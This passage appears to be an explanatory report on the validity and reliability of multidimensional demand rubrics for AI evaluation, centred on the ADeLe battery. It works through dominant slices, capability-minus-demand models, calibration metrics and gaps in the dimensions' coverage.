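# Validity and reliability of multidimensional rubrics for evaluating AI capabilities

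## What is a demand rubric, and what would make it valid and reliable?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI systems. The result is usually one percentage, the share of questions that a system answered correctly. Some evaluators now also rate each question before the test on a small set of dimensions, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, according to how much of each it requires. The written instructions for these ratings are called a demand rubric. The evaluators then use a system's successes and failures to estimate how capable it is on each dimension. Their conclusions depend on the rubric and on the people or language models that apply it.

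### What a percentage leaves out

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) begins with the language model DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. From that average alone, we would estimate the same chance of success on a very easy problem from the exam as on a very hard one.

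A score on one benchmark also does not carry over to others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* paper of the same title, tested a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, 61.8% on the easy half of an Olympiad benchmark called OlymMATH, and 13.3% on the hard half. All of these supposedly test mathematical reasoning, so someone could cite the first score as evidence that the model can reason, or the last as evidence that it cannot.

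The percentages differ so much because accuracy depends on both what the system can do and what the questions require. Demand ratings are meant to separate the two by describing what each item (one question or problem) requires. A battery is a collection of items assembled to measure several capabilities. A construct is the property that a test is meant to measure; *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes it as a theoretical attribute, such as a capability, that cannot be observed directly. An item's demand level is its rating on one demand rubric, usually from 0 to 5, and its demand profile is the list of its levels on all dimensions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains the profile as what a fully competent solver must have to answer correctly.

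An item can be hard in one respect and trivial in the rest, which a single rating of "difficulty" would hide. In the Sally–Anne task, a classic test of whether a child understands false beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for this item on mind modelling, since the solver must reason about a belief that differs from the facts, and level 0 on quantitative reasoning. Their other rubrics would plausibly give it a 0 for knowledge of natural science, which the story doesn't involve, and a 1 for volume, a scale of working time on which level 1 runs from one second to one minute.

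A system's capability level on a dimension is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, so systems and items are placed on the same scale. The levels on all dimensions make up the system's capability profile. In the preprint's toy example with four dimensions, a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. Comparing them shows why the system will probably fail. The item requires 4 on the second dimension, where the system has only 2, and the system's surplus on the third dimension does not make up for this.

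The same comparison can explain the scattered mathematics scores. The small DeepSeek model has capability levels of 4.5 on quantitative reasoning, 4.3 on logical reasoning and 4.2 on inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K item requires 2, 1 and 0 on these dimensions, while a typical item from the hard half of OlymMATH requires about 4, and on some dimensions 5. The model's capabilities are therefore ample for GSM8K but marginal for the harder OlymMATH items. This explanation is attractive, but it depends on the quality of the ratings.

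These examples all come from ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), the best-documented battery of this kind. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, Microsoft Research and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy started the project, according to the Leverhulme Centre's project page, *ADeLe v1.0*. The preprint dates from March 2025 and the *Nature* paper from April 1, 2026. The battery holds 16,108 text items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each item on 18 rubrics, and the researchers then tested 15 language models on the battery. Eleven of the rubrics concern general capabilities and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, are "extraneous" dimensions, which make an item harder without changing the capability it requires. For example, a question with ten easy additions is harder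 than a question with one if a single slip makes the whole answer wrong. A nineteenth number, unguessability, measures how unlikely a lucky guess is.

### One rubric in full

Each ADeLe rubric describes the construct and then defines six levels, with three example tasks for each. The table below condenses the spatio-physical reasoning rubric from Zhou and colleagues' supplement, which contains the full set.

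| Level | What the task requires | Example tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No spatial relations to picture or manipulate | Copying text between documents; reciting a memorised string of numbers |
| 1, very low | Recognising a static, visible arrangement | Finding the shape that matches a template without turning it; judging whether a plate lying on a book is stable |
| 2, low | A common-sense physical prediction, or a simple manipulation of one or two objects | Judging by eye whether a box will go through a door; predicting whether soft clay flattens under pressure |
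| 3, intermediate | Several spatial relations together, with transformations in sequence | Following street directions past a bridge and a post office; predicting whether a falling vase breaks |
| 4, high | Building a mental model and working through complex transformations of it | Predicting how shadows change as a lamp moves around a solid object; keeping track of football players who move relative to one another |
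| 5+, very high | Many transformations at once, or long chains of physical interaction | Tracing two laser beams off five mirrors to see whether they cross; writing assembly instructions for a complex machine |

The description above the levels includes an instruction to consider the minimum way of solving the task, because spatial thinking often helps with problems that do not strictly need it. One example at level 1 is an Olympiad problem in which somebody cuts a polygon with 2,019 sides along 2,019 diagonals, and the solver must find the smallest possible number of pieces. The same problem is an example of level 5+ in the logical-reasoning rubric. Most people would start by drawing, so a rater who imagined how a person would naturally approach the problem could easily have put it higher on the spatial scale.

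The knowledge rubrics use a simpler scale. For natural science, levels 1 to 5+ correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The water cycle is at level 2, Newton's laws at 3 and molecular orbital theory at 4.

A profile can show that a system is stronger in logic than in social understanding only if the two scales share a unit. Zhou and colleagues wanted their scales to be comparable, so they used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can solve an item at level *l*: one in ten at level 2, one in a thousand at level 4. They leave a proper calibration to future work. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) has its own set of 18 rubrics, where most adults would meet a level 1 demand and only a small minority would meet a level 5 demand. It does not assume that a 4 on working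 memory equals a 4 on understanding other minds.

### Rating the task and grading the answer

In AI evaluation, "rubric" can also mean a grading rubric, which is a set of written criteria for scoring a system's response to a task. A demand rubric is for rating the task itself. The Sally–Anne item, for example, has its rating of 4 on mind modelling before any system sees the question. A grader later decides whether an answer such as "she will look in the basket" is correct.

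ADeLe uses language models both to rate the demands of tasks and to grade responses, and records both judgements on short numerical scales. According to the prompts in the supplement, GPT-4o rates a demand by reading the rubric and the task, reasoning step by step and ending with a whole number from 0 to 5. For grading, a model receives the task, the system's response and the correct answer, and replies with one number from 1 to 5, where 5 means surely correct. The grader can use a known answer because the battery leaves out tasks without one. Evaluators of essays or medical advice have no such answer key, so they use long grading rubrics.

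A wrong grade affects one system's result on one item, but a wrong demand level misdescribes the item for every system tested on it, and may do so in a consistent direction. Raters also should not know how AI systems performed on the items. If they gave Olympiad problems a 5 because models fail them, explaining the failures by that rating would be circular. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which applies the ADeLe rubrics to test items with human results, therefore gives its rating model the item and the scoring rules but no system's output.

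### Reliability

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. In *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME), a standard reference for human testing, the chapter *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014) treats differences between qualified raters and random differences between alternate forms of a test as sources of error. For demand rubrics, this means checking whether different raters assign the same level to the same item, and whether a different sample of items would produce much the same capability profile.

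Loose wording is enough to make a rubric unreliable. In ADeLe's rubric for formal sciences, the examples at level 1 include the names and properties of basic shapes, while those at level 3 include basic geometric shapes and their properties. Two careful raters could place the same question about triangles two levels apart, and both could cite the rubric in support. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as a rater at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output. A model at this setting will tend to repeat its rating when asked again, but that is no evidence that another rater would agree. There are several indices of agreement between raters, and they can give quite different impressions of the same data.

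High agreement between raters is also not enough to make a rubric valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks, which can reproduce the same score every time while systematically covering too little of what they are supposed to measure. Raters who use the same rubric will agree on whatever it describes, even if that differs from what its title names.

ADeLe's scale for customary everyday knowledge is arguably a case of this. It is meant to measure what most people in a given society pick up through daily life and popular media. But its examples at level 5+ are gift-giving taboos across cultures, business etiquette in the major regions of the world, and table manners in different societies, which hardly anyone picks up through daily life in one place. Two raters would no doubt both give 5+ to a question about gift-giving taboos around the world, because the rubric lists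 that example. Their agreement would not show whether the top of the scale measures everyday knowledge or specialized knowledge of other cultures.

### Validity

The glossary of the ADeLe supplement defines validity in the traditional way, as the degree to which a test measures what it is designed to measure. Bandalos (2018) notes in *Validity* that specialists have never agreed on one definition, and AI evaluators have often not considered validity at all. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly less than half came without any justification or evidence of construct validity. For demand rubrics, validity divides fairly naturally into coverage, distinctness and prediction.

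*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term content validity for coverage, meaning whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the construct or only the part that is easy to measure. A set of dimensions can lack content validity even if every scale is excellent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that their rubrics do not fully cover navigation. When a system fails a route-planning item because it cannot navigate, an evaluator with no navigation scale will attribute the failure to something else, perhaps logic. The resulting profile will then misstate the system's logic ability as well as omit navigation.

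Demand scales should be distinct from one another. If two scales always rose and fell together, nobody could tell which of the two capabilities a failing system lacked. Measures of related things should agree (convergent evidence), and measures of unrelated things should not (discriminant evidence); *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both tests to 56 benchmarks. The 2,019-sided polygon helps tell two scales apart because it is very high on one and very low on the other. To see whether such items are common, researchers compute a Spearman correlation. They rank all items on each scale and measure how closely the two rankings match, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (no tendency either way) to 1 (the same order). The result depends only on ranks, so it does not depend on the step from 1 to 2 being as large as the step from 4 to 5.

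Prediction is the most practical of the tests. If the demand levels capture what makes items hard for a system, they should help predict its results on items it has not yet attempted. These predictions usually come from an assessor, a statistical model that learns from a system's past successes and failures to estimate its chance of success on a new item.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the assessor separates the system's successes from its failures. It is the chance that the assessor gave a randomly chosen item the system solved a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen item it failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

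Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely predicted probabilities of success match actual success rates. Researchers sort the predictions into bins (ten of equal width in ADeLe) and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of items the system solved. If an assessor predicts a 70% chance of success for each of 100 items in a bin and the system solves 60, the gap is 0.10. ECE is the average gap across all bins, weighted by the number of items in each bin, so 0 is ideal.

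An assessor can have a high AUROC and poor calibration, or good calibration and a low AUROC. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance of success to every item the system will solve and 80% to every item the system will fail. The ranking is perfect, so AUROC is 1, but the system fails every item that was given an 80% chance. In contrast, someone who predicts the benchmark score of 79.8% for every problem in the mathematics contest will be almost perfectly calibrated on that contest but have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

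## How do ratings of tasks become a profile of an AI system?

When a system fails an item that requires several capabilities, the wrong answer does not show which was missing, so evaluators need a rule for such items. ADeLe takes one dimension at a time and sets aside the items on which some other dimension is more demanding. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* fits all dimensions together with a statistical model in which success depends on capability minus demand. Depending on the method, evaluators may attribute the same failure to different capabilities.

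### From raw items to successes and failures

Zhou and colleagues randomly drew up to 500 items from each of their 63 tasks, 21,996 in total. To remove items without a dependable answer key, they had GPT-4o score every item from 1 to 5 for the accuracy of its key, for objectivity and for clarity, and dropped the 16% that got a 1 on any of these. This filter was rough, since a researcher who checked 50 of the items with the lowest score for accuracy agreed with GPT-4o in 32% of cases and could not tell in 62%.

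GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded GPT-4o's answers. The researchers kept only the items where both graders marked the answer right or both marked it wrong, which removed about 12% and left the final 16,108. They checked 100 gradings by hand and found 98 correct, so grading errors are probably a minor problem here.

The researchers looked for benchmarks on which models of about GPT-4's strength scored below 75%, so that trivial items would not fill the ADeLe battery. This means they selected tasks partly because models failed at them. An everyday task at demand level 3 is therefore probably easier for such a model than a level-3 item in ADeLe, and capability levels from the battery may be somewhat too low as a guide to everyday tasks.

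### One dimension at a time

Ideally, we would measure a system's capability level on natural-science knowledge with pure items, which require this knowledge at levels 1 to 5 and nothing else. Hardly any exist, since even a plain chemistry question requires some reading. We could also measure the success rate for every combination of levels on all the dimensions, but Zhou and colleagues put the number of combinations at 6^19, or about 600 trillion, and each would need at least one item.

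Their compromise is the dominant slice. For a given dimension and level, it consists of the items that have exactly that level on the dimension and no higher level on any other. In their three examples, all at level 2 on identifying relevant information, a question about population stays in the slice because it has 0 or 1 on every other dimension. A question about a Baron Todd drops out because it has a 3 on attention and on two other dimensions. A question about a 58-year-old man drops out because it has a 5 on knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine.

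The two excluded items still count in other slices. The medical question belongs to the applied sciences slice at level 5, and the Baron Todd question belongs to three slices at level 3. An item counts only at its highest level, once for each dimension that reaches that level. The level 0 slices are always empty, because an item there would have to make no demand on any dimension.

The evaluators next compute the share of items that the system solved in each slice. For one dimension this gives at most five points, one for each level from 1 to 5, and they fit a logistic curve through them:

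*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*x* − *b*)))

Here *x* is the demand level and *P*(*x*) is the chance of success. The curve passes through 50% at *x* = *b*, and *k* sets how steeply it falls. A steep curve means the dimension separates the system's successes from its failures well. For example, the curves for attention are steep, while those for knowledge of social sciences are rather flat.

Two further choices affect the fit. Every level with at least 100 items has the same weight, and levels with fewer items have proportionally less. The researchers also add an imaginary point, called the anchor, with zero success at level 20 and as much weight as all the real points together. The anchor makes the curve come down eventually, but it is an assumption about tasks that nobody has written. It hardly matters for a system that fails most items at level 5. When a system still solves most of them, a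 large part of the curve lies beyond the data, which becomes a problem with newer models.

The capability level is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. For a logistic curve, the area works out as

level = *b* − ln *P*(0) / *k*

where *P*(0) is the height at which the curve starts. If the curve starts near 100%, the logarithm is close to zero and the level equals *b*. Reading an ADeLe level as the 50% point is therefore about right for capable systems.

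For weak systems, the area under the curve can be clearly higher than the level at which the system succeeds half the time. With *b* = 2 and *k* = 0.5, the curve starts at 73% and falls to 50% at level 2, but the area gives a capability level of 2.6. Some early models have curves that start far lower. Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model that solved 10% of the battery, often repeated the prompt instead of answering it, and a model like that will fail questions that require almost no ability. Its 50% point could even be negative. Zhou and colleagues chose the area partly because they wanted a scale with a true zero, and the area can never fall below zero. However, a general failure to follow instructions lowers the level on every dimension, and the profile does not distinguish this failure from a lack of knowledge or logic.

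### Why harder items lower the accuracy but not the level

Zhou and colleagues use Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, as an example. Its slices for natural-science knowledge hold 3,785 of the 16,108 items, none at level 1, and the model solved 62% of them. The fitted curve gives a capability level of 4.3. According to the rubric, the model should have slightly better than even odds on a question that requires undergraduate science (level 4) and worse than even odds on one that requires graduate science (level 5), as long as nothing else in the question is more demanding.

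Suppose someone replaces each of the 699 level-5 items with 500 copies of itself. Level 5 then makes up 99% of the items, and the model's accuracy falls from 62% to below 40%, roughly its success rate at that level. Its capability level stays at 4.3, because the copies don't change the success rate within level 5 and the fit gives each point on the plot equal weight. If the fit weighted every item equally instead, the copies would pull the curve towards the level-5 point and could change the capability level.

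From this, Zhou and colleagues conclude that a capability level does not depend on the distribution of tasks, whereas accuracy does. The example supports a weaker claim, because it changes the number of items at each level but not the items themselves. Replacing the 699 items with others that require both level-5 science and heavy calculation would probably change the success rate at level 5, and the capability level with it. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues concede that dominant slices depend on the correlations between dimensions in the battery, and that calibration may be poor when the items are less pure.

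A smaller battery, called ADeLe-Light, has 6,179 items. It was made by randomly removing 90% of the items whose ten nearest neighbours had almost identical demand profiles. The AI systems' profiles computed from it were nearly the same as those from the full battery, which suggests that the full battery is larger than it needs to be. This result does not tell us much about a battery with a different mix of demands, since both versions draw on the same 20 benchmarks.

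ADeLe levels are also independent of which other systems are tested, and this kind of independence is better supported. Item response theory, a standard approach in human testing, uses everyone's answers to estimate item difficulty and test takers' ability together, so both estimates can shift when the group changes. Human populations are fairly stable, but the population of AI systems changes every few months. The supplement mentions two statistical analyses of language models, done a few months apart. One found three underlying factors, and the other found only one. A system's ADeLe level is based only on its own answers, so the release of new models would not change it.

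Zhou and colleagues repeated the computation for 15 language models on all 18 dimensions. Levels on the knowledge dimensions mostly rose with model size. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, on identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, on mind modelling. The researchers urge caution about the mind modelling result because it rests on only about 300 items.

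### What the slices miss

The dominant slice works best for a system whose capabilities are all at a similar level, but language models are often uneven. A system with a true level of 5.5 on quantitative reasoning and 1.5 on natural-science knowledge will probably fail a calculation about reaction rates that requires 4 and 3, because it lacks the necessary knowledge of chemistry. But quantitative reasoning is the higher demand, so the failure counts only in the curve for that capability, where the system's level was well above what the item required, and not in the curve for natural science.

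A few such items would have little effect. But suppose they make up half of the quantitative slice at level 4, and the system solves 10% of them and 80% of the rest. Its success rate at level 4 is then 45%, and its estimated level on quantitative reasoning would probably be below 4 instead of 5.5. The error lowers the estimates of strong capabilities, most of all for the most uneven systems, so a profile can look flatter than the system is. A stricter slice, in which every other demand had to be at least two levels lower, would reduce the error. But it would also discard many items, and dimensions like mind modelling already have few.

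An error in the opposite direction occurs when one capability makes up for the lack of another. The supplement calls such capabilities compensatory and gives the example of recognising a person by voice when the picture is too noisy. Similarly, a rater may give a 3 on quantitative reasoning to a question that asks on which weekday the *Titanic* sank, since the solver can work out the day with calendar arithmetic. A system trained on enough history can recall the day instead, and its success will then count as evidence of quantitative reasoning.

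The atypicality rubric is meant to deal with familiar material of this kind, but it does not keep familiar items out of a slice, because they have a low level on atypicality and a slice excludes only items with a higher level on another dimension. Lucky guesses are a related problem. The battery allows multiple-choice questions with four options, which a system that knows nothing will answer correctly a quarter of the time. Zhou and colleagues left a guessing term out of their curve because ADeLe already measures unguessability, but that measure is not used to select the items for a slice.

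The slices also give equal weight to items that are hard in very different ways. In the curve for logical reasoning, an item with a 5 on that dimension and at most 2 on everything else counts the same at level 5 as an item with a 5 on all 18 dimensions, although the second would be harder for nearly any system. If a system had an independent 70% chance of meeting each demand at its limit, it would solve 70% of the items with one such demand and only 34% of those with three. Its level would therefore depend on which kind of item was more common in the battery. The item with eighteen 5s also enters all 18 curves, so failing it lowers the whole profile.

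This makes the finding on mind modelling harder to interpret. An item that requires 3 on mind modelling and 3 on logic belongs to both slices. If a reasoning model solves more of these items than an ordinary model, its level on mind modelling will rise even if the reason is better logic. With about 300 items in the slices, a modest number of such ties could affect the finding.

These errors don't affect ADeLe's main predictions of success, because the assessors that make those predictions learn from all of an item's ratings at once and never use the capability levels. Accurate predictions from an assessor are therefore not evidence that the levels are right.

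### Capability minus demand

The workplace study does not use slices. Its battery has 19,535 items, each rated by GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with the two ratings averaged. The researchers reduced the initial 18 dimensions to eight by dropping two on which the raters disagreed and merging others that tended to occur together.

The system has a capability *c* on each dimension, and each item has a demand *D*. The difference between them is the margin:

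*m* = *c* − λ*D*

The slope λ sets how much harder an item becomes with each level, and the researchers fix it at 1. A positive margin means that the system has more of the capability than the item requires. Dimensions on which the item has a demand of 0 drop out. The model then combines the remaining margins into one number, adds an intercept α, and converts the sum *z* into a chance of success:

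*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The important decision is how to combine the margins. If the model averages them, capabilities compensate for one another, and a large surplus on one dimension can cancel a shortfall on another. If it takes only the lowest margin, the weakest capability decides everything. The soft minimum lies between the two. Its formula is

*z* = α − (1/τ) ln(average of e^(−τ*m*))

where the temperature τ determines how much the lowest margin dominates. As τ approaches 0, the soft minimum becomes the plain average, and as τ grows it approaches the lowest margin.

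Suppose a system has capabilities 3 and 1, and an item has demands 2 and 3. With λ = 1, the margins are 1 and −2. Their average is −0.5, which (with α = 0) gives a 38% chance of success. For the soft minimum at temperature 1, we average e^(−1) = 0.37 and e^2 = 7.39 to get 3.88. The negative logarithm of 3.88 is −1.36, which gives a 20.5% chance of success. The table shows how the result changes from full compensation to none.

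| Pooling rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the margins | −0.50 | 37.8% |
| Soft minimum, temperature 0.5 | −1.02 | 26.6% |
| Soft minimum, temperature 1 | −1.36 | 20.5% |
| Soft minimum, temperature 2 | −1.65 | 16.0% |
| Lowest margin only | −2.00 | 11.9% |

The margins can also be expressed as odds. The system's odds would be about 2.7 to 1 in favour on an item that required only the first capability, and about 7.4 to 1 against on one that required only the second. Averaging the margins is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the two odds. The soft minimum at temperature 1 takes their harmonic mean, which is much closer to the smaller value.

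Swapping the two capabilities shows how this handles uneven profiles. The system now has 1 and 3, and the item still requires 2 and 3, so the margins are −1 and 0. The shortfall is on the first dimension, but ADeLe would count a failure against the second, because its demand is higher. In the capability-minus-demand model, the first capability contributes most to the predicted failure. If the system does badly on many items like this, the fit will lower the estimate of its first capability and change the second little.

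Both pooling rules still handle items with several demands poorly, because they average over the dimensions that an item requires. The researchers average so that items with many demands remain comparable to items with few. But an item with eight demands, each with a margin of 1, then has the same predicted chance of success as an item with only one such demand. An extra requirement can even raise the predicted chance of success, although it never makes a real task easier. If the item in the table required only the second capability, the margin would be −2 and the chance of success 11.9%. Adding the first requirement, which the system comfortably meets, raises the chance to 20.5% under the soft minimum and to 37.8% under the average.

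Profiling reverses the earlier calculation, inferring a system's capabilities from its answers. The researchers use Bayesian inference, which starts from a provisional distribution for each capability (here centred on 3, with a standard deviation of 0.8) and revises it in light of the system's successes and failures. The resulting distribution is wide where the battery provides little information about a capability and narrow where it provides a lot, so it shows how uncertain the estimate is, which a single number such as 4.3 would not.

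### A test on invented systems

Nobody knows the true capabilities of a real AI system, so the researchers invented 20 systems and gave each eight known capabilities. They used the model to simulate each system's answers to the whole battery, then fitted the model to these answers and checked whether it recovered the capabilities they had put in.

The researchers first tried five temperatures. With plain averaging, the correlation between true and estimated capabilities was weakest on three dimensions that nearly every item requires: information integration and control (0.61), language (0.67) and semantic memory (0.73). If every item requires both language and semantic memory, averaging uses only their sum, so a system with levels of 4 and 2 has the same predicted results as one with 2 and 4. With the soft minimum, the predictions differ because the weaker capability matters more. At temperature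 1, the three correlations rose to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.92, although the one for instrumental reasoning fell from 0.89 to 0.76. The researchers chose this temperature because its lowest correlation was higher than the lowest at any other setting.

If we raise all of a system's capabilities by 1 and lower its intercept by 1, every prediction stays the same. For example, a system with capabilities 3 and 1 and intercept 0 gets the same predictions as one with capabilities 4 and 2 and intercept −1. We can therefore learn the shape of a system's profile from its answers, meaning how far each capability lies above or below the system's average, but not the average itself.

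The simulation confirmed this. With a separate intercept for each system, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.92 for shape but only 0.12 for overall level. When all systems shared one intercept, shape stayed at 0.92 and level rose to 0.98, as good as when the researchers supplied the true intercept. This difference matters when choosing between systems. When the researchers ranked the simulated systems by their suitability for various work activities, the rankings correlated with the correct ones at 0.14 under separate intercepts and 0.91 under a shared one.

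These good results show that the fitting procedure can recover eight capabilities from 19,535 items with these demand profiles, provided that the model is true. But the same model produced and analysed the answers, and the researchers say that the test cannot establish whether the model's assumptions hold for real tasks. The simulated systems combined their capabilities by a soft minimum at the same temperature that the fit assumed. The simulation also treated the recorded demand levels as free of rating error. All the systems had the same intercept by design, so the shared-intercept fit was bound to do well. If real systems differ in, for example, how reliably they follow the answer format, a shared intercept will turn that difference into a difference in capability.

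The real profiles also lie partly outside the range covered by the recovery test. The true capabilities of the invented systems ran from 1.08 to 4.60, while the profiles of six real systems from Google and OpenAI averaged 5.59 for semantic memory and 0.29 for object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The capabilities were also harder to tell apart in the real data. By one measure, the data could separate 6.7 of the eight capabilities for the invented systems and 5.2 for the real ones. A recovery test with profiles like those of the real systems would be more informative, even if the same model were still used to generate the data and fit it.

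A system with a higher average over the eight capabilities does not necessarily solve more items. GPT-4o mini has a slightly higher average than GPT-5 nano (2.79 against 2.75) but solved fewer items (48.7% against 56.0%). This can happen because a very high score on one capability raises the average but does little for success on items where another capability is the limiting factor. GPT-4o mini is far ahead on language (4.93 against 2.22) but behind on action planning and simulation (0.03 against 1.34).

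Unlike ADeLe, the model places the systems relative to one another because they share an intercept, so adding a system to the fit or removing one may shift the levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 3.70, the highest of the six, can be compared with the other five systems' averages but not with a figure from a separate fit.

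## Do the dimensions cover what real tasks demand?

ADeLe's 18 dimensions cover written questions with a known answer fairly well. They cover much less of work that involves looking, listening, moving or acting over many steps. They were derived from a broader list of 14 abilities, which included hearing and movement.

### Where the dimensions come from

In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) wanted to know which human abilities AI tools might extend, as a notebook extends memory. No standard catalogue of cognitive abilities existed, so they combined lists from three fields. They took Thurstone's primary mental abilities and the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model from human psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities through tests. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, about ten broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and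 many narrow ones at the bottom. The other lists came from a book on animal cognition and from surveys of what AI researchers study and test.

Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* how these lists were combined. The compilers matched synonyms and merged related terms. They kept two abilities separate if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other. They left out specific skills such as driving, very general traits such as creativity, and personality. This method is sensible, but it relies on what the compilers could imagine, and abilities that are separate in principle may still overlap in practice.

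Tolan and colleagues used the 14 abilities to connect jobs with AI research. A chess benchmark, for example, can be relevant to jobs that don't involve chess, because many of them also require planning and memory. Six annotators went through 59 work tasks and marked the abilities that each one absolutely required. They did this in two rounds and discussed the first before starting the second. An ability counted as required if at least two of the six had marked it.

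Their yes/no rubric does not record how much of each ability a task requires. For "resolving conflicts and negotiating", all six annotators marked communication and only two marked quantitative and logical reasoning, but the rubric lists both among the seven abilities the task requires. It would also mark quantitative reasoning as required both for adding up a restaurant bill and for pricing an insurance policy. Zhou and colleagues started from this rubric and replaced the yes or no with their levels from 0 to 5+.

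### What the rubrics leave out

Zhou and colleagues adapted seven of the 14 abilities and subdivided some of them to get the 11 general capabilities in ADeLe. The table compares the two lists.

| Ability in the list of 14 | In ADeLe |
|---|---|
| Attention and search | Kept |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Kept |
| Mind modelling and social interaction | Kept |
| Comprehension and expression | Split into two scales |
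| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Split into two scales |
| Metacognition (judging one's own knowledge and thinking) | Split into three scales |
| Navigation | Only spatio-physical reasoning |
| Memory; sensorimotor interaction; visual processing; auditory processing; planning and acting; communication; emotion and self-control | No scale of their own |

Some of these omissions follow from the choice of systems to evaluate, since a model that only reads text has no use for auditory processing. Zhou and colleagues also argue that human constructs such as working memory and processing speed tell us little about machines. However, all six of Tolan's annotators agreed that carrying heavy loads requires sensorimotor interaction and navigation. ADeLe has no scale for sensorimotor interaction and covers only part of navigation, so its demand profile for this task would be almost empty, even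 though no language model can do the task on its own.

Leaving out planning and acting matters more now that AI systems increasingly work as agents. An agent repairing software has to choose an action, look at the result and choose again, perhaps hundreds of times. The volume scale reflects how long such a task takes, but does not distinguish many independent steps from a sequence in which one early mistake spoils everything after it.

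Zhou and colleagues also added scales, including the five for areas of knowledge. Tolan and colleagues had left knowledge out because they did not consider knowledge and experience suitable properties of AI. That view was reasonable for the specialised systems they had in mind, but it doesn't suit language models, which learn a vast number of facts in training. A list of dimensions can therefore go out of date as AI systems change.

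### What the battery leaves out

A capability can also have a good rubric but hardly any items that test it. Zhou and colleagues say that the ADeLe benchmarks demand little spatio-physical reasoning, mind modelling, social-science knowledge or everyday knowledge. These four are among the five dimensions with the most ratings of 0.

Within each dimension's dominant slices, the researchers correlated the demand level with success. If higher levels make items harder, the correlation should be negative, and it was for 17 of the 18 dimensions. The researchers attribute the exception, spatio-physical reasoning, to a shortage of suitable items and advise against dropping the dimension. They may be right, but the result would look the same if the rubric failed to describe what makes spatial problems hard. A larger set of spatial items at levels 3 to 5 would help distinguish between these explanations.

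The battery barely tests verbal expression, because it leaves out tasks without an answer key, such as essays, letters to angry customers and explanations for nervous patients. Many items require only a single letter or number as an answer. The researchers estimated how much each dimension contributes to predictions of success by shuffling its ratings among the items and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Mind modelling, verbal comprehension and verbal expression contributed least. A dimension cannot contribute much to predicting results on items that barely require it, so this finding does not show that these capabilities matter little to AI systems.

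A missing rubric is harder to fix than a shortage of items. If the battery has too few social items, evaluators can add some and rate them with the existing rubric, but if a rubric is missing, they have to write one and rate all 16,108 existing items with it.

### What a benchmark actually requires

Evaluators can use the same rubrics to check whether a benchmark measures what its designers say it does. They rate every item and plot how many fall at each level of each dimension. Zhou and colleagues use these plots to check a benchmark's sensitivity and specificity. A benchmark is sensitive if it has enough items at every level of the capability it is supposed to measure, and specific if its items require no other capability. They found that many of the 20 benchmarks in ADeLe lacked one or the other.

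Suppose a test of logical reasoning has 1,000 items, of which 900 are at level 3 on logic and half also require level 4 knowledge of law. The test is not sensitive, because systems with logic levels of 5 and 6 will both pass nearly everything. It is not specific either, because a system that reasons well but knows no law will fail many items. Someone who saw only that system's score, say 55%, would probably conclude that its logic was mediocre.

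No written test can be strictly specific, because every question requires some reading. A more useful standard is that the other demands should be too low to affect the result, which depends on the system being tested. Any recent language model can handle level 2 reading, but that demand would distort a very weak model's score on a logic test.

The benchmarks also differ on the extraneous dimensions. An assessor given only the ratings for atypicality, volume and unguessability reached an average AUROC of 0.742 on held-out items from familiar tasks. It could therefore predict a model's successes fairly well without information about a question's subject or the reasoning it required.

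Zhou and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to measure. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because long and unusual questions also tend to be demanding in other ways. When the researchers removed the three extraneous dimensions and kept the other 16, AUROC fell only from 0.838 to 0.827, so the other ratings already contained most of the predictive information in those three.

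The battery in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* illustrates poor sensitivity. Every item requires language, but 97% require it only at level 1 or 2. On the eight merged dimensions, no item reaches level 5 and few reach level 4. The AI systems' average level of 5.59 on semantic memory, the memory for facts, is therefore higher than any item required. This estimate depends heavily on the statistical model and is weak evidence of how the systems would handle a level 5 task.

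### Smaller and different sets of dimensions

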